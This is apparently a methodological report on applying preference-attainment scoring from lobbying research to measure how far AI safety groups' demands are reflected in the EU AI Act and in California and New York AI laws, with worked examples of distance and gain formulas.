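# Scoring AI safety groups' positions against final AI laws: the preference-attainment method

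## What preference attainment measures and which laws are scored

Preference attainment is a political science method that compares what an interest group asked for with what the final law contains. Researchers have used it mostly to study lobbying in Brussels and Washington. Applied to AI policy, it can help assess whether AI safety groups, the organisations that press governments to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, got what they wanted in the AI laws that legislatures have passed since 2024.

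Preference attainment starts from a list of demands and checks each one against the final text of a law. Existing accounts of who influenced the European Union's AI Act use other evidence, and they conflict. The critical essay *AI Safety* (2024) argues that enthusiasm for AI safety had some latent influence on the text. In the draft of April 2021 the word "safety" mostly concerned the safety of people, but by the deal of December 2023 it had shifted towards the safety of the AI itself. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which monitors lobbying in Brussels, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that corporate interests accounted for 78 per cent of the meetings on AI that high-level Commission officials held in 2023, and that two start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, worked through the French and German governments to dilute the rules for developers. Both accounts could be partly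 right, but the first relies on a change of vocabulary and the second largely on access to officials.

### The basic terms

Suppose a town council is reviewing the speed limit on a street beside a school. The limit is 50 km/h. The parents' association would most like 30, which is its *ideal point*. It asks for 20 in its leaflets because it expects to bargain, so 20 is its *stated position*. If the council agrees on nothing, the limit stays at 50, which is the *reversion point*, the policy that holds without a new decision. The council votes for 40, which is the *outcome*.

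An *issue* is one point of dispute on which the actors' positions fall along a single scale, here the number on the sign. Whether to add a cycle lane would be a separate issue, and the parents may care about it much less. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to a given actor.

*Preference attainment* is the degree to which the outcome matches what an actor wanted, whatever caused the match. A *distance score* measures how far the outcome is from the actor's position, so a smaller score means more success. The parents' distance score is 10 km/h from their ideal point, or 20 km/h from their leaflet. A *gain score* measures how much closer the outcome is to the actor's position than the reversion point was. The parents' gain score is 10 km/h, in this case the same from either the ideal point or the leaflet.

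*Influence* is a stronger claim. It means that the parents caused the council to choose a different limit than it otherwise would have. If the transport ministry had already ordered every town to adopt 40 near schools, the parents would have got the same result by staying at home. The political theorist Brian Barry called this *luck*, which means getting the outcome one wanted without having caused it. The parents' scores are the same whether they had influence or luck.

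Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, treat influence as control over outcomes rather than over resources or other actors. On this view, a large budget and many ministerial meetings do not show that a group has influence. They also warn against equating voiced positions with preferences. Because bargainers exaggerate, a group may be content with a law that falls well short of its public demands.

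### Three ways of studying influence

Dür (2008) explains in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* why influence is hard to measure. Groups lobby officials, but they also campaign in public and help to decide who holds office, and businesses can affect policy merely because governments worry about where they will invest. Groups also work against one another, so a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. Some influence also occurs before there is a formal proposal. Dür divides the methods for measuring influence into process-tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment.

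Process-tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step. The researcher uses documents and interviews with lobbyists and officials to try to establish every link between what a group did and what the authorities decided. In 1995, Maria Green Cowles used this approach to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists played a role in the Single European Act, citing its access to leaders, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. A researcher who knows one case this well can test rival explanations against it. Dür nevertheless expects the approach to underestimate influence, because some links leave no evidence. When a conversation happens in private, a strict researcher may take the lack of evidence as proof that nothing happened. Researchers also lack a standard for what counts as "influential". In one of Dür's examples, an oil companies' forum had helped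 to fend off a European compensation fund for oil pollution that it vehemently opposed, but the case study still rated the forum as not particularly influential because the questions at stake were technical.

Attributed influence is what people say about who has influence. Researchers ask groups about their own influence or their rivals', or they ask outside experts. This is comparatively simple, and respondents can consider every channel of influence at once. But the answers measure reputation. A group may exaggerate its importance to please its members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and experts may just repeat the common view that big companies are powerful. Dür notes that on EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained of the other's power.

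Preference attainment, which the rest of this report applies to AI, compares outcomes with groups' ideal points without examining the process that produced them. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz studied 15 legislative proposals by the European Commission, measuring how much closer each country's final position was to a group's ideal point than the lead ministry's initial position had been. Christine Mahoney coded whether the outcomes of 26 issues reflected what the lobbyists on each had wanted. Because only the result counts, the approach can detect influence through almost any channel, including secret lobbying, and a researcher can repeat it over many issues.

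Dür expects the method to overestimate influence because a match counts in a group's favour even if something else produced it. In AI policy, one obvious alternative cause is public opinion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development. A legislator could vote for a clause because it is popular, and the match would still count in favour of the Center for AI Safety if the group had supported the same clause.

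Preference attainment tends to overestimate influence, but it can underestimate the influence of a group that held off a worse law, or one whose allies already sat in the legislature and needed no persuading. Researchers have still adopted the method widely. In *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, Vannoni (2016) wrote that it had "monopolised" recent research on interest group influence, and that a discussion of what it does and does not do was still missing.

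### Who counts as an AI safety group

The working definition of an AI safety group is an organisation whose main policy aim is to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Several organisations clearly fit. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that lobbies in Brussels and the United States. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research organisation. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, grew out of a youth movement. The Secure AI Project works on state legislation in the United States.

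Some groups are harder to classify. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, names the three co-sponsors of California's SB 1047, the outside organisations that backed the bill and helped to shape it: the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. Economic Security Project Action works mainly on economic security and concentrated corporate power, so it would count as a safety group if classified by the bill it sponsored but not if classified by its main aim. Individuals can also fit more than one category. According to the same post, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was also a safety adviser at Elon Musk's company xAI.

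Digital-rights groups focus on people whom AI systems already affect, for example through policing, hiring or welfare decisions. After the EU adopted the AI Act, Liberties, a European civil-liberties organisation, discussed the forthcoming guidance on the Act's bans and a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, and called on the authorities to hear from marginalised groups. Most of this falls outside the rules for general-purpose models, so scoring a rights group on those rules alone would cover only a small part of what it wanted from the Act.

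AI companies have a commercial stake in the rules, and their trade bodies often oppose the bills that safety groups sponsor. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, declared itself committed to safety but objected that SB 1047 would burden open-source developers and limit start-ups' access to advanced models. Self-description is therefore a poor test of whether an organisation is a safety group, so the definition depends on the organisation's main aim.

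The result depends on which groups are scored together. Suppose three safety groups each attained 60 per cent of their demands and two digital-rights groups each attained 20 per cent. The safety groups average 60 per cent, but all five groups, pooled as "civil society", average 44 per cent on the same laws. Pooling can also combine gains with losses. If *AI Safety* is right that attention to the safety of AI systems displaced attention to the safety of people, the same redrafting was a gain for some of these groups and a loss for others, and a pooled average would hide both.

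### The four laws

The EU AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The relevant chapter, Articles 51 to 56, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains.

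The duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute. An amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement against providers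 of general-purpose models began on schedule (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

California's SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The legislature passed it on 29 August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to Longterm Wiki's *California SB 1047*. Because the bill never became law, its outcome and its reversion point are both the absence of a statute. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, saw a division within the AI community in the fight over the bill.

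SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is California's second attempt. After vetoing the first bill, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it is enacted but not yet in force. According to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, Hochul's version gave developers longer to report safety incidents and lowered the fines. The outcome to score is the signed version, because it is the one that binds developers. Scoring the legislature's version would overstate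 how much the bill's supporters achieved.

This comparison excludes two newer state laws. Illinois's SB 315, of July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813, of September 2026, lets organisations earn an official designation as independent verifiers of AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that SB 813 does not require developers to use one. A group that failed to get an audit requirement in California may since have got one in Illinois, but scores for the four laws above don't include that success.

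### Published research on the question

As of December 2026, no published study appears to score AI safety groups against the final text of any of these laws. Existing studies cover broader sets of actors or measure something else.

In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) used a dataset on the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors to argue that business is less successful overall than citizen groups in EU lawmaking. Business could protect its interests where interest groups were not in conflict or where the European Parliament had a restricted role. This is a reason not to assume that AI safety groups lost because companies had more money. It is weak evidence, though, because "citizen groups" is a far wider category than AI safety groups and the study predates the AI Act by years.

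Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, used computer-assisted text analysis of the public consultation on the EU AI Act and found that the smaller coalition of civil society groups did better than anticipated. The final Act was still two years away, so the finding concerns an intermediate stage of the law. Kappert (2023), in *Who has access?*, studied which groups gained access to the Parliament and the Commission, not whether they succeeded, and a thesis by Noršić looked at Croatian interest groups. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores two of the laws at issue, giving 58.1 to the EU AI Act and 53.3 to the RAISE Act on safety and security. Those scores describe the documents' themes, and measuring preference attainment would also require each group's demands.

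*What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis by Lake (2026), is the closest study. Lake took 326 of the 440 position papers that organisations submitted to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, used fixed rules to sort their policy claims into themes, and grouped the papers into six clusters by what they emphasised. He then compared each cluster's emphasis with that of the Commission's 2020 White Paper and the final Act. Between the two texts, the match weakened least for papers that emphasised standards, oversight and regulatory design, and most for those that emphasised innovation or industry's concerns, with papers that emphasised rights in between. Lake attributes the pattern to the form of law itself, in which a demand that officials can turn into an enforceable duty survives drafting better than a broad principle does. He expressly declines to treat the match as evidence of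 influence.

The thesis leaves the question open for AI safety groups. None of its six clusters is an AI safety cluster, and the clusters cut across organisational types. Non-governmental organisations, for example, supplied only 43.5 per cent of the papers in the rights-oriented cluster. A safety group that wrote about audits and standards could have been placed with the technical papers, and one that wrote about harm to society with the rights papers, so their apparent success could have differed. Emphasis is also an imprecise measure of a group's position, because a paper can discuss oversight at length in order to ask for less of it. The papers date from 2020, and even the Commission's draft of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the comparison omits the demands that safety groups later made about that chapter.

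## How the score is calculated

Lake's thesis compared how much position papers and legal texts covered a theme. To score preference attainment, a researcher has to compare specific demands with specific clauses. Political scientists have several formulas for turning that comparison into a number, and different formulas can rank the same groups in different orders.

### Counting demands

The simplest formula is a tally. The researcher lists what a group asked for, reads the law, and marks each demand "yes", "partly" or "no". If a yes earns one point and a partly earns half a point, then

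score = (number of yes + ½ × number of partly) ÷ number of demands

Suppose a group made ten demands, and the law fully meets four of them, partly meets three and does not meet three. If each partial match earns half a point, the group scores (4 + 1.5) ÷ 10, or 55 per cent. The half point is only a convention. The score would be 40 per cent with no credit for partial matches and 70 per cent with full credit.

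The tallies that Dür reviews code each item only as yes or no. In his own work on trade policy, he split the EU's position in the Doha round of world trade talks into 19 aspects, and took agreement with business demands on many of them as a sign of business influence. He argues that crude codes form a finer scale when added up over many cases, and that coding errors plausibly cancel out. Both advantages depend on having many disputed points. If an AI law has only eight, two doubtful codings can move a group's score by 25 percentage points.

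A tally also gives full credit for provisions that were never at risk. If a group asks the legislature to keep an existing whistleblower protection that no one has proposed removing, and the legislature keeps it, that still counts as a yes for the group.

### Distance and gain

The other formulas need a scale. The researcher draws a line from 0 to 100 for each issue and places the actors and the law on it. Writing x for the actor's position and O for the outcome,

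distance = |x − O|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its direction. As Dür and colleagues state, this assumes that preferences are single-peaked and symmetric, meaning that each actor has one favourite point, likes outcomes less the further they are from it, and dislikes a miss of the same size equally on either side. Symmetry is doubtful for some AI issues. A safety group at 80 might mind a law at 60 much more than a law at 100, but the formula treats them as equally bad because both are 20 points away.

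Distance also leaves out where policy started. In a hypothetical case from Dür and colleagues, actor A stands at 20, actor B stands at 50, and the outcome is 35. Each is 15 points from the outcome, so on distance they did equally well. But if the reversion point is 20, actor A already had what it wanted and the law moved policy away from its position, while actor B started 30 points from its ideal and the law halved that gap.

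The gain score captures the difference. With RP for the reversion point,

gain = |x − RP| − |x − O|

An actor's gain is how far it would have been from its ideal without a law, minus how far it is from its ideal under the final law. Actor A's gain is 0 − 15 = −15, and Actor B's is 30 − 15 = 15.

The reversion point is usually the status quo, but the two can differ. If an existing law is about to expire, for example, the reversion point is the situation after it lapses.

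### An invented example: reporting safety incidents

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a legislature is considering whether to require AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. On the scale, 0 means no duty to report, which is the reversion point, and 100 means the strict duty in the bill as introduced. A safety group's position is at 80 and a company's is at 30. The legislature passes a law at 60.

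The safety group is 20 points from the outcome and the company is 30 points from it. On distance, then, the group did a little better. The gain scores are much further apart:

safety group: |80 − 0| − |80 − 60| = 80 − 20 = 60

company: |30 − 0| − |30 − 60| = 30 − 30 = 0

The company's score of zero means that it neither gained nor lost. It wanted a weak duty, and the strong one it got was as far from that ideal as no duty at all would have been.

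When a law moves policy from 0 to 60, every actor at 60 or above gains 60. An actor between 0 and 60 gains twice its position, minus 60, so it breaks even at 30, halfway between the old policy and the new one. No actor can gain or lose more than the distance the policy moved.

One consequence is that the gain score cannot distinguish a moderate supporter of the law from a radical one. A second safety group at 100 would also gain 60, although the law fell 40 points short of its demand. This is also why the parents in the speed-limit example gained 10 km/h whether the calculation started from their ideal point or from their leaflet, since both lay beyond the outcome. Exaggeration does distort the score when an actor's true ideal point falls short of the outcome. If the safety group would really have been happiest at 40 and asked for 80 only as a bargaining position, its true gain was 40 − 20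 = 20, and the score based on its public demand is three times too high. (Extreme demands can also stretch the scale itself, which changes everyone's numbers.)

The choice of reference point can matter even more. If the researcher measures from the bill as introduced, at 100, instead of from the status quo, the company scores higher than the safety group, although their positions and the law are the same. The safety group was 20 points from the bill and is 20 points from the law, so its gain falls from 60 to 0. The company was 70 points from the bill and is 30 from the law, so its gain rises from 0 to 40.

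Measuring from the status quo shows how an actor fared over the whole process, which is why Dür and colleagues chose it. Measuring from the bill shows who benefited from the amendments. Schneider and Baltz similarly measured from the lead ministry's initial position. If the safety group helped to write the bill, its main achievement is already in the reference point, and every later compromise counts against it. People who call New York's RAISE Act "defanged" are comparing it with the version that the legislature passed. A weakened act can still be a gain for its supporters when measured from a reversion point of no state law.

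When a bill fails, as SB 1047 did, every actor's gain is zero.

### Wins, draws and losses

A gain of 20 on incident reporting may not be worth the same as a gain of 20 on fines. The two scales have different end points, and nothing guarantees that their units match. Dür and colleagues treat distances as comparable across issues, but they check their results with a cruder version of the score that depends less on that assumption:

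- 1 (win) if the gain is more than five points
- 0 (draw) if the gain or loss is five points or less
- −1 (loss) if the loss is more than five points

In the invented example, the safety group wins and the company draws. The five-point margin prevents a researcher from declaring a winner because of a tiny difference in placement, but it also means that gains of 6 and 60 points each count as one win.

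They also try a score that combines gain and distance:

ratio score = (gain + 100) ÷ (distance + 100)

This score runs from 0 to 2. An actor that started at its ideal point and stayed there scores 1. The safety group at 80 scores 160 ÷ 120, or 1.33, and its more radical ally at 100 scores 160 ÷ 140, or 1.14. The gain score ties these two groups, but this formula separates them because it also lowers an actor's score the further the law is from its demand.

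### Paired comparisons

Verschuren and Arts (2005), in *Quantifying influence in complex decision making by means of paired comparisons*, offer an approach that compares actors directly with one another. For every pair, the researcher asks which actor's position was closer to the final decision. Actor i, compared with actor j, scores

- 1 if |xᵢ − O| < |xⱼ − O|
- ½ if |xᵢ − O| = |xⱼ − O|
- 0 if |xᵢ − O| > |xⱼ − O|

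Readers using the formula from Dür's 2008 article should be careful, because the article reverses the two inequality signs, so the more distant actor scores 1. This looks like a slip. Dür introduces the method as a measure of whose preference was closer to the outcome, and later objects that it disadvantages actors with extreme preferences, which would make no sense if more distant actors scored higher. Dür and colleagues also cite Verschuren and Arts for the idea that the closer actor is more successful.

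After scoring the pairs, the researcher is supposed to remove the points that an actor gained through something other than its own influence, such as a powerful ally or an outside event. This requires a series of qualitative judgements about causes. The remaining points add up to a measure of relative influence. Without this adjustment, the total measures only preference attainment.

Dür lists several advantages of the method, including that it gives a graded result even for a single case and takes account of groups that lobby against each other. But the work grows quickly with the number of actors, since n actors make ½n(n − 1) pairs. Nine actors make 36 pairs, and 28 make 378.

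His objection about extreme actors is more serious for AI safety groups, which may ask for much more than they expect to get. Verschuren and Arts applied the method to the negotiations over the 1992 climate convention. The United States came out with substantially less influence than the EU or Japan, and only slightly more than the oil-exporting countries. Dür suspects that this is because the method looks at closeness to the outcome and ignores how far an actor moved it. The same thing happens in the invented example once the second safety group joins it:

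| Invented actor | Distance | Gain from no law | Gain from the bill | Ratio score | Pair points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group at 80 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Safety group at 100 | 40 | 60 | −40 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Company at 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0.77 | 1 |

The group at 100 ties for first on gain from the status quo but comes last on distance, pair points and gain from the bill. Its supporters and critics could easily cite only the measures that suit them.

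### The gain score applied to 70 EU proposals

Dür and colleagues applied the gain score to EU legislation as part of INTEREURO, a research project on interest groups in Europe. They drew a random sample of Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010 and kept mainly those that at least two of five news outlets had mentioned. They could not complete an interview for 55 of the 125 proposals in the sample, in some cases because nobody had lobbied, which left 70 proposals.

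They then held 95 structured interviews, averaging 70 minutes each, with the Commission officials who had handled these proposals. Each official first named up to three points on which stakeholders had disagreed. For each point, the official put the two most divergent non-state actors at the ends of a line from 0 to 100 and placed the others between them. The official then placed the Commission, the Council, the European Parliament and those member states with a clear position, followed by the final outcome. Last, the researchers asked where policy would have ended up if the institutions had failed to agree, and the answer gave the reversion point. *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (LSE, 2015), the researchers' summary for general readers, describes the work as "highly labour-intensive".

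The interviews produced 112 issues and 1,043 actor positions, of which 651 belonged to business. An organisation active on several issues appears several times, so there are 461 different actors. The researchers could score 925 of the positions because some outcomes and reversion points were missing.

One issue was car tyre noise. Tyre and car manufacturers opposed any tightening of the existing targets, so their position was 0, which was also the reversion point. Environmental groups demanded a limit of 71 decibels on all passenger car tyres, which put them at 100. The final law set limits of between 70 and 74 decibels, depending on the width of the tyre. The official who knew the file judged this to be three quarters of the way towards the environmental groups' position, or 75. The manufacturers' gain is therefore 0 − 75 = −75 and the environmental groups' gain is 100 − 25 = 75. Both numbers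 depend on one person's view of how a range of limits compares with a single limit, so they are less precise than they look.

Because so much depended on officials' memories, the researchers checked some of their answers. The Commission had held formal consultations on about half of the proposals, and interest groups had submitted written positions. Two coders independently read these papers and placed each group at the left, middle or right of the issue, and a third person settled disagreements. The researchers converted the officials' placements to the same three categories and compared 251 of them with the coders'. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.87 (confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92). The coders found the issue that the official had named in all but 12 submissions.

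That strongly supports the officials' placement of groups, at least to the nearest third of the scale. Every gain score also depends on their placement of outcomes and reversion points, which a consultation paper written before the law could hardly confirm.

The mean gain was 25.16 for citizen groups and −1.82 for business. By the cruder measure, 65 per cent of citizen groups won and 12 per cent lost, while 39 per cent of business actors won and 44 per cent lost. The business average was therefore close to zero even though most business actors either won or lost. The scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 51 points.

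The paper also gives a different mean for business, −7.31, which it says is for the full sample, and compares it with a mean of 7.74 on the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied. The −7.31 is most likely mislabelled. If it is the mean for issues where citizen groups did lobby, the three means are consistent, provided that a little over a third of the business scores come from the 39 issues. Whichever reading is correct, business gained less than citizen groups.

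### How business could be closer and still gain less

On the typical issue, business was closer to the final law than citizen groups were. The median reversion point was 0, meaning little regulation at EU level, and the median outcome was 50. The median position was 27 for business and 100 for citizen groups, so business was 23 points from the outcome and citizen groups were 50. Business would therefore do clearly better on a score based on distance from the outcome.

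Gain scores calculated from the same medians reverse the order. Business was 27 points from its ideal before the law and 23 points after it, a gain of 4. Citizen groups went from 100 points away to 50, a gain of 50. Business gained little because it wanted a small change and the law overshot its ideal by almost as much as the status quo had fallen short. Citizen groups wanted a very large change and got half of it. These figures describe an imaginary issue made up of medians, so they differ from the mean gains above.

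The formula itself could produce this result, because an actor that wants to keep the status quo can score no higher than zero. Of the business actors in the study, 228, or 36 per cent, were in this position. A company that fully succeeds in fighting off a costly new duty scores zero, the same as a company that got a law halfway between good and bad. But when Dür and colleagues dropped every actor whose ideal point equalled the reversion point, their findings did not change. The findings were also much the same when they counted some unfinished proposals as failures, with outcomes equal to the reversion point.

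The objection still has some force, because the Commission mostly proposes new regulation and tends to propose what it expects to pass. A study that begins with its proposals will therefore include many laws that moved towards the groups asking for regulation. In the main statistical model, which controls for factors such as the level of conflict and a group's technical knowledge, a group's gain was 0.84 points lower for each extra point of distance between its position and the Commission's. Business still gained about 20 points less than citizen groups after this adjustment, so agreement with the Commission does not explain the whole difference.

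The gap between business and citizen groups also depended on the level of conflict and on the European Parliament's role. Where interest groups were in sharp conflict, business averaged −8.65 and citizen groups 28.13. Where conflict was low, the averages were 9.57 and 15.76. When the Parliament was a full co-legislator, business averaged −2.64 and citizen groups 30.78. When it mostly had only a right to be consulted, business averaged 23.59 and citizen groups 14.05. The AI Act was contentious and the Parliament was a co-legislator, so this evidence suggests that conditions favoured groups asking for more regulation. A positive gain for AI safety groups would therefore be unsurprising.

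### How much the formula changes the findings

In *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014) used simulations and the INTEREURO data to compare versions of the score. They found that including a reversion point changed the assessments of success, but the exact method of including it made little difference.

The second conclusion needs some qualification. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* reports in its notes a correlation of only 0.54 between the gain score calculated as a difference and the gain score calculated as a fraction, so each version accounts for less than a third of the variation in the other. Squaring the distances, which makes a miss of 40 count four times as much as a miss of 20, matters far less. The squared and unsquared versions correlate at 0.97.

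The same difference appeared when Dür and colleagues repeated their main analysis with the ratio score. They describe the results as substantially the same, and business still did worse than citizen groups, but its disadvantage was about half as large when measured in standard deviations. With the ratio score, the disadvantage was 0.10 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.50, or a fifth of a standard deviation. With the plain gain score, it was about 20 points on a measure with a standard deviation of 51, or two fifths.

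With hundreds of scores, a researcher can tolerate some disagreement between the formulas, because the question is usually which type of actor does better on average. But when a study compares a few AI safety groups on four laws, readers will look at the score of one group on one law, where the formulas disagree most. It makes sense to publish each actor's position, the outcome and the reversion point alongside the score, so that anyone can recalculate it. Distance and gain should both be reported, since they measure different things. A researcher may also want to weight issues by their salience to each group, though the INTEREURO team decided against this.

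Differences are even larger when researchers use a method other than preference attainment. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, surveyed 312 organisations and other stakeholders in Swiss energy policy and compared three measures of their influence: preference attainment, the influence they claimed for themselves, and the influence others credited them with. Who appeared influential varied substantially with the measure. Money for political purposes predicted influence on all three measures, but positively on only some, so better-funded groups could seem more or less influential depending on the measure.

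## Choosing which issues to count

All of these formulas need a list of issues, which the researcher has to write. A law on AI can contain dozens of provisions, most of which nobody disputed. The researcher's choice of which disputes to count, and how finely to divide them, can change a group's score as much as the choice of formula does.

Suppose a safety group publishes eight demands. A legislator puts four of them into a bill, and the legislature removes one before passing the rest.

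| Invented demand | Reached a bill | In the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | yes | yes |
| Incident reports | yes | yes |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | yes |
| Annual outside audits | yes | no |
| Licences to train large models | no | no |
| A pause on the largest training runs | no | no |
| Strict liability for disasters | no | no |
| Government tests before release | no | no |

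The group attained three of its eight demands, or 38 per cent. Only four of the eight reached a bill, and counting just those raises the score to 75 per cent. The lower figure measures how much of the group's programme became law, and the higher one measures how the group did in the disputes that the legislature took up. Both are correct, but readers can't tell which one a published score represents unless it comes with its denominator.

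### How earlier studies drew their samples

*The Power of Specialization* (Schneider and Baltz, 2003) started with 15 Commission proposals from a larger project's sample of about 70, which covered 1997 to 2000 and a range of policy areas and procedures. A proposal had to be "sufficiently controversial" to qualify. Interviewers then asked experts in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to name the points in dispute, which produced 108 issues across the four countries.

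Dür objects that a sample of proposals misses any cases in which lobbyists persuaded the Commission to drop an idea before it published anything. Limiting the sample to controversial proposals removes other cases, because a proposal may pass quietly when interest groups have already shaped it to their liking. Schneider and Baltz also stopped at each government's negotiating position, so their scores do not cover the bargaining that followed in Brussels.

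According to Dür, Mahoney (2007) chose the EU issues for *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* by asking a random sample of people lobbying the EU institutions which issue they had worked on most recently. This gave her 26 issues. Asking about the most recent issue makes it harder for lobbyists to pick their proudest victory, and it can bring in issues on which no official proposal exists.

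The weak point is the list of lobbyists. When Dür was writing, the EU had no equivalent of the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires lobbyists to register. He warned that a sample from the EU's own registers would miss lobbying through national governments. This could be a serious gap for the AI Act if Corporate Europe Observatory is right that Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha lobbied through the French and German governments.

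Frank Baumgartner and colleagues identified 98 issues by putting the same question to randomly chosen lobbyists in Washington. They then identified the actors on each issue, with their positions, resources and coalitions. Dür reports that they found, among other things, that money was a weak predictor of success and that business was only slightly more successful than other actors. The American register gave this project a better list to sample from, but it covered only the federal government, so a similar study today would leave out state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

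Sampling through lobbyists also favours issues with many lobbyists. An issue with 50 has many more chances of being selected than an issue with two, and a problem nobody lobbies on cannot be selected.

The findings may differ partly because of how each study chose its sample. Citizen groups gained far more than business in the INTEREURO study, which sampled Commission proposals, while business had a slight advantage in the Washington study. But the two projects also used different measures in different political systems, so the gap cannot be attributed to sampling alone.

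Dür suggests combining the two ways of finding issues. A study of AI laws could do this by reading the bills and collecting what lobbyists asked for. Its sample would still not be random, because the researcher picked the EU AI Act and the three American bills for their prominence. Animal Ask, an organisation that researches lobbying campaigns for animals, notes in a review of the field that scholars already concentrate on controversial, highly visible issues, where theory predicts that lobbying is least effective. Results from these four laws may therefore not generalise well to less visible decisions, such as technical standards.

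### Demands that never reach a bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to step in if they did not. None of the four laws orders such a pause or requires developers to obtain a licence before training a model. A researcher who takes the issues from the texts of the laws will therefore leave out both demands, and the score of any group that wanted them will omit two issues on which it lost.

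How much failed demands affect a group's score depends on the formula. A failed demand has a gain of zero, so if a group gained 60 on each of three issues, adding three failed demands halves its mean gain to 30. The distance formula is harsher, because a group at 100 on licensing, with the outcome at 0, gets the worst possible score on that issue.

The same omission hides successes by the group's opponents. A company that wanted no licensing got its way, but no clause records this. Animal Ask points out that when an interest group keeps a reform off the agenda, researchers have very little to observe. A list based only on bills will therefore tend to overstate how much safety groups attained and hide some of what industry attained. Industry lobbying did not necessarily defeat every demand missing from the bills, since legislators may have had no interest in some of them.

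Some demands disappear even earlier, because groups are more likely to lobby where they expect to succeed. A safety group that most wants licensing may ask only for transparency, so its public list consists largely of demands it thought it could win. Researchers can recover some of the missing demands from older manifestos and open letters, but not those a group never voiced.

A demand can also return in a later bill. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new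 finding. This emergency power over particular models is much narrower than the general pause demanded in the 2023 letter, so the bill would meet that demand only in part even if it passed.

The same bill has a licensing system, but it licenses the independent verification organisations that would assess the largest developers. A researcher who searched for the word "license" could easily credit a safety group with winning a demand that the bill does not meet.

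### Whose list

A safety group's list of issues would probably start with audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but its opponents may care most about something else. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, partly because the law risked fragmenting regulation, but he signed it. CCIA's central issue is whether states should make these rules at all, which a list of the safety duties in a Californian statute would leave out.

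In June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which shows how much the choice of issues could matter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's requirements on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, along with its three-year restriction on state laws. If Congress had passed the draft unchanged, a safety group that had asked for those four requirements would score four out of four on its own list. A trade body that had asked only for federal rules to override state ones could also claim full marks, or nearly, since the override would last only three years. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced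 AI.

Combining both sides' lists solves most of this problem, but some groups will have no position on some issues. Schneider and Baltz had the same problem in their case studies of an EU proposal on taxing savings. They assumed that an actor without a position was indifferent between the lead ministry's starting point and the result if the proposal failed, so they placed it halfway between the two. With only a few safety groups, an invented position could change the results noticeably. Leaving the cell empty and stating how many issues each group's score covers is safer.

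### Wins that leave no text

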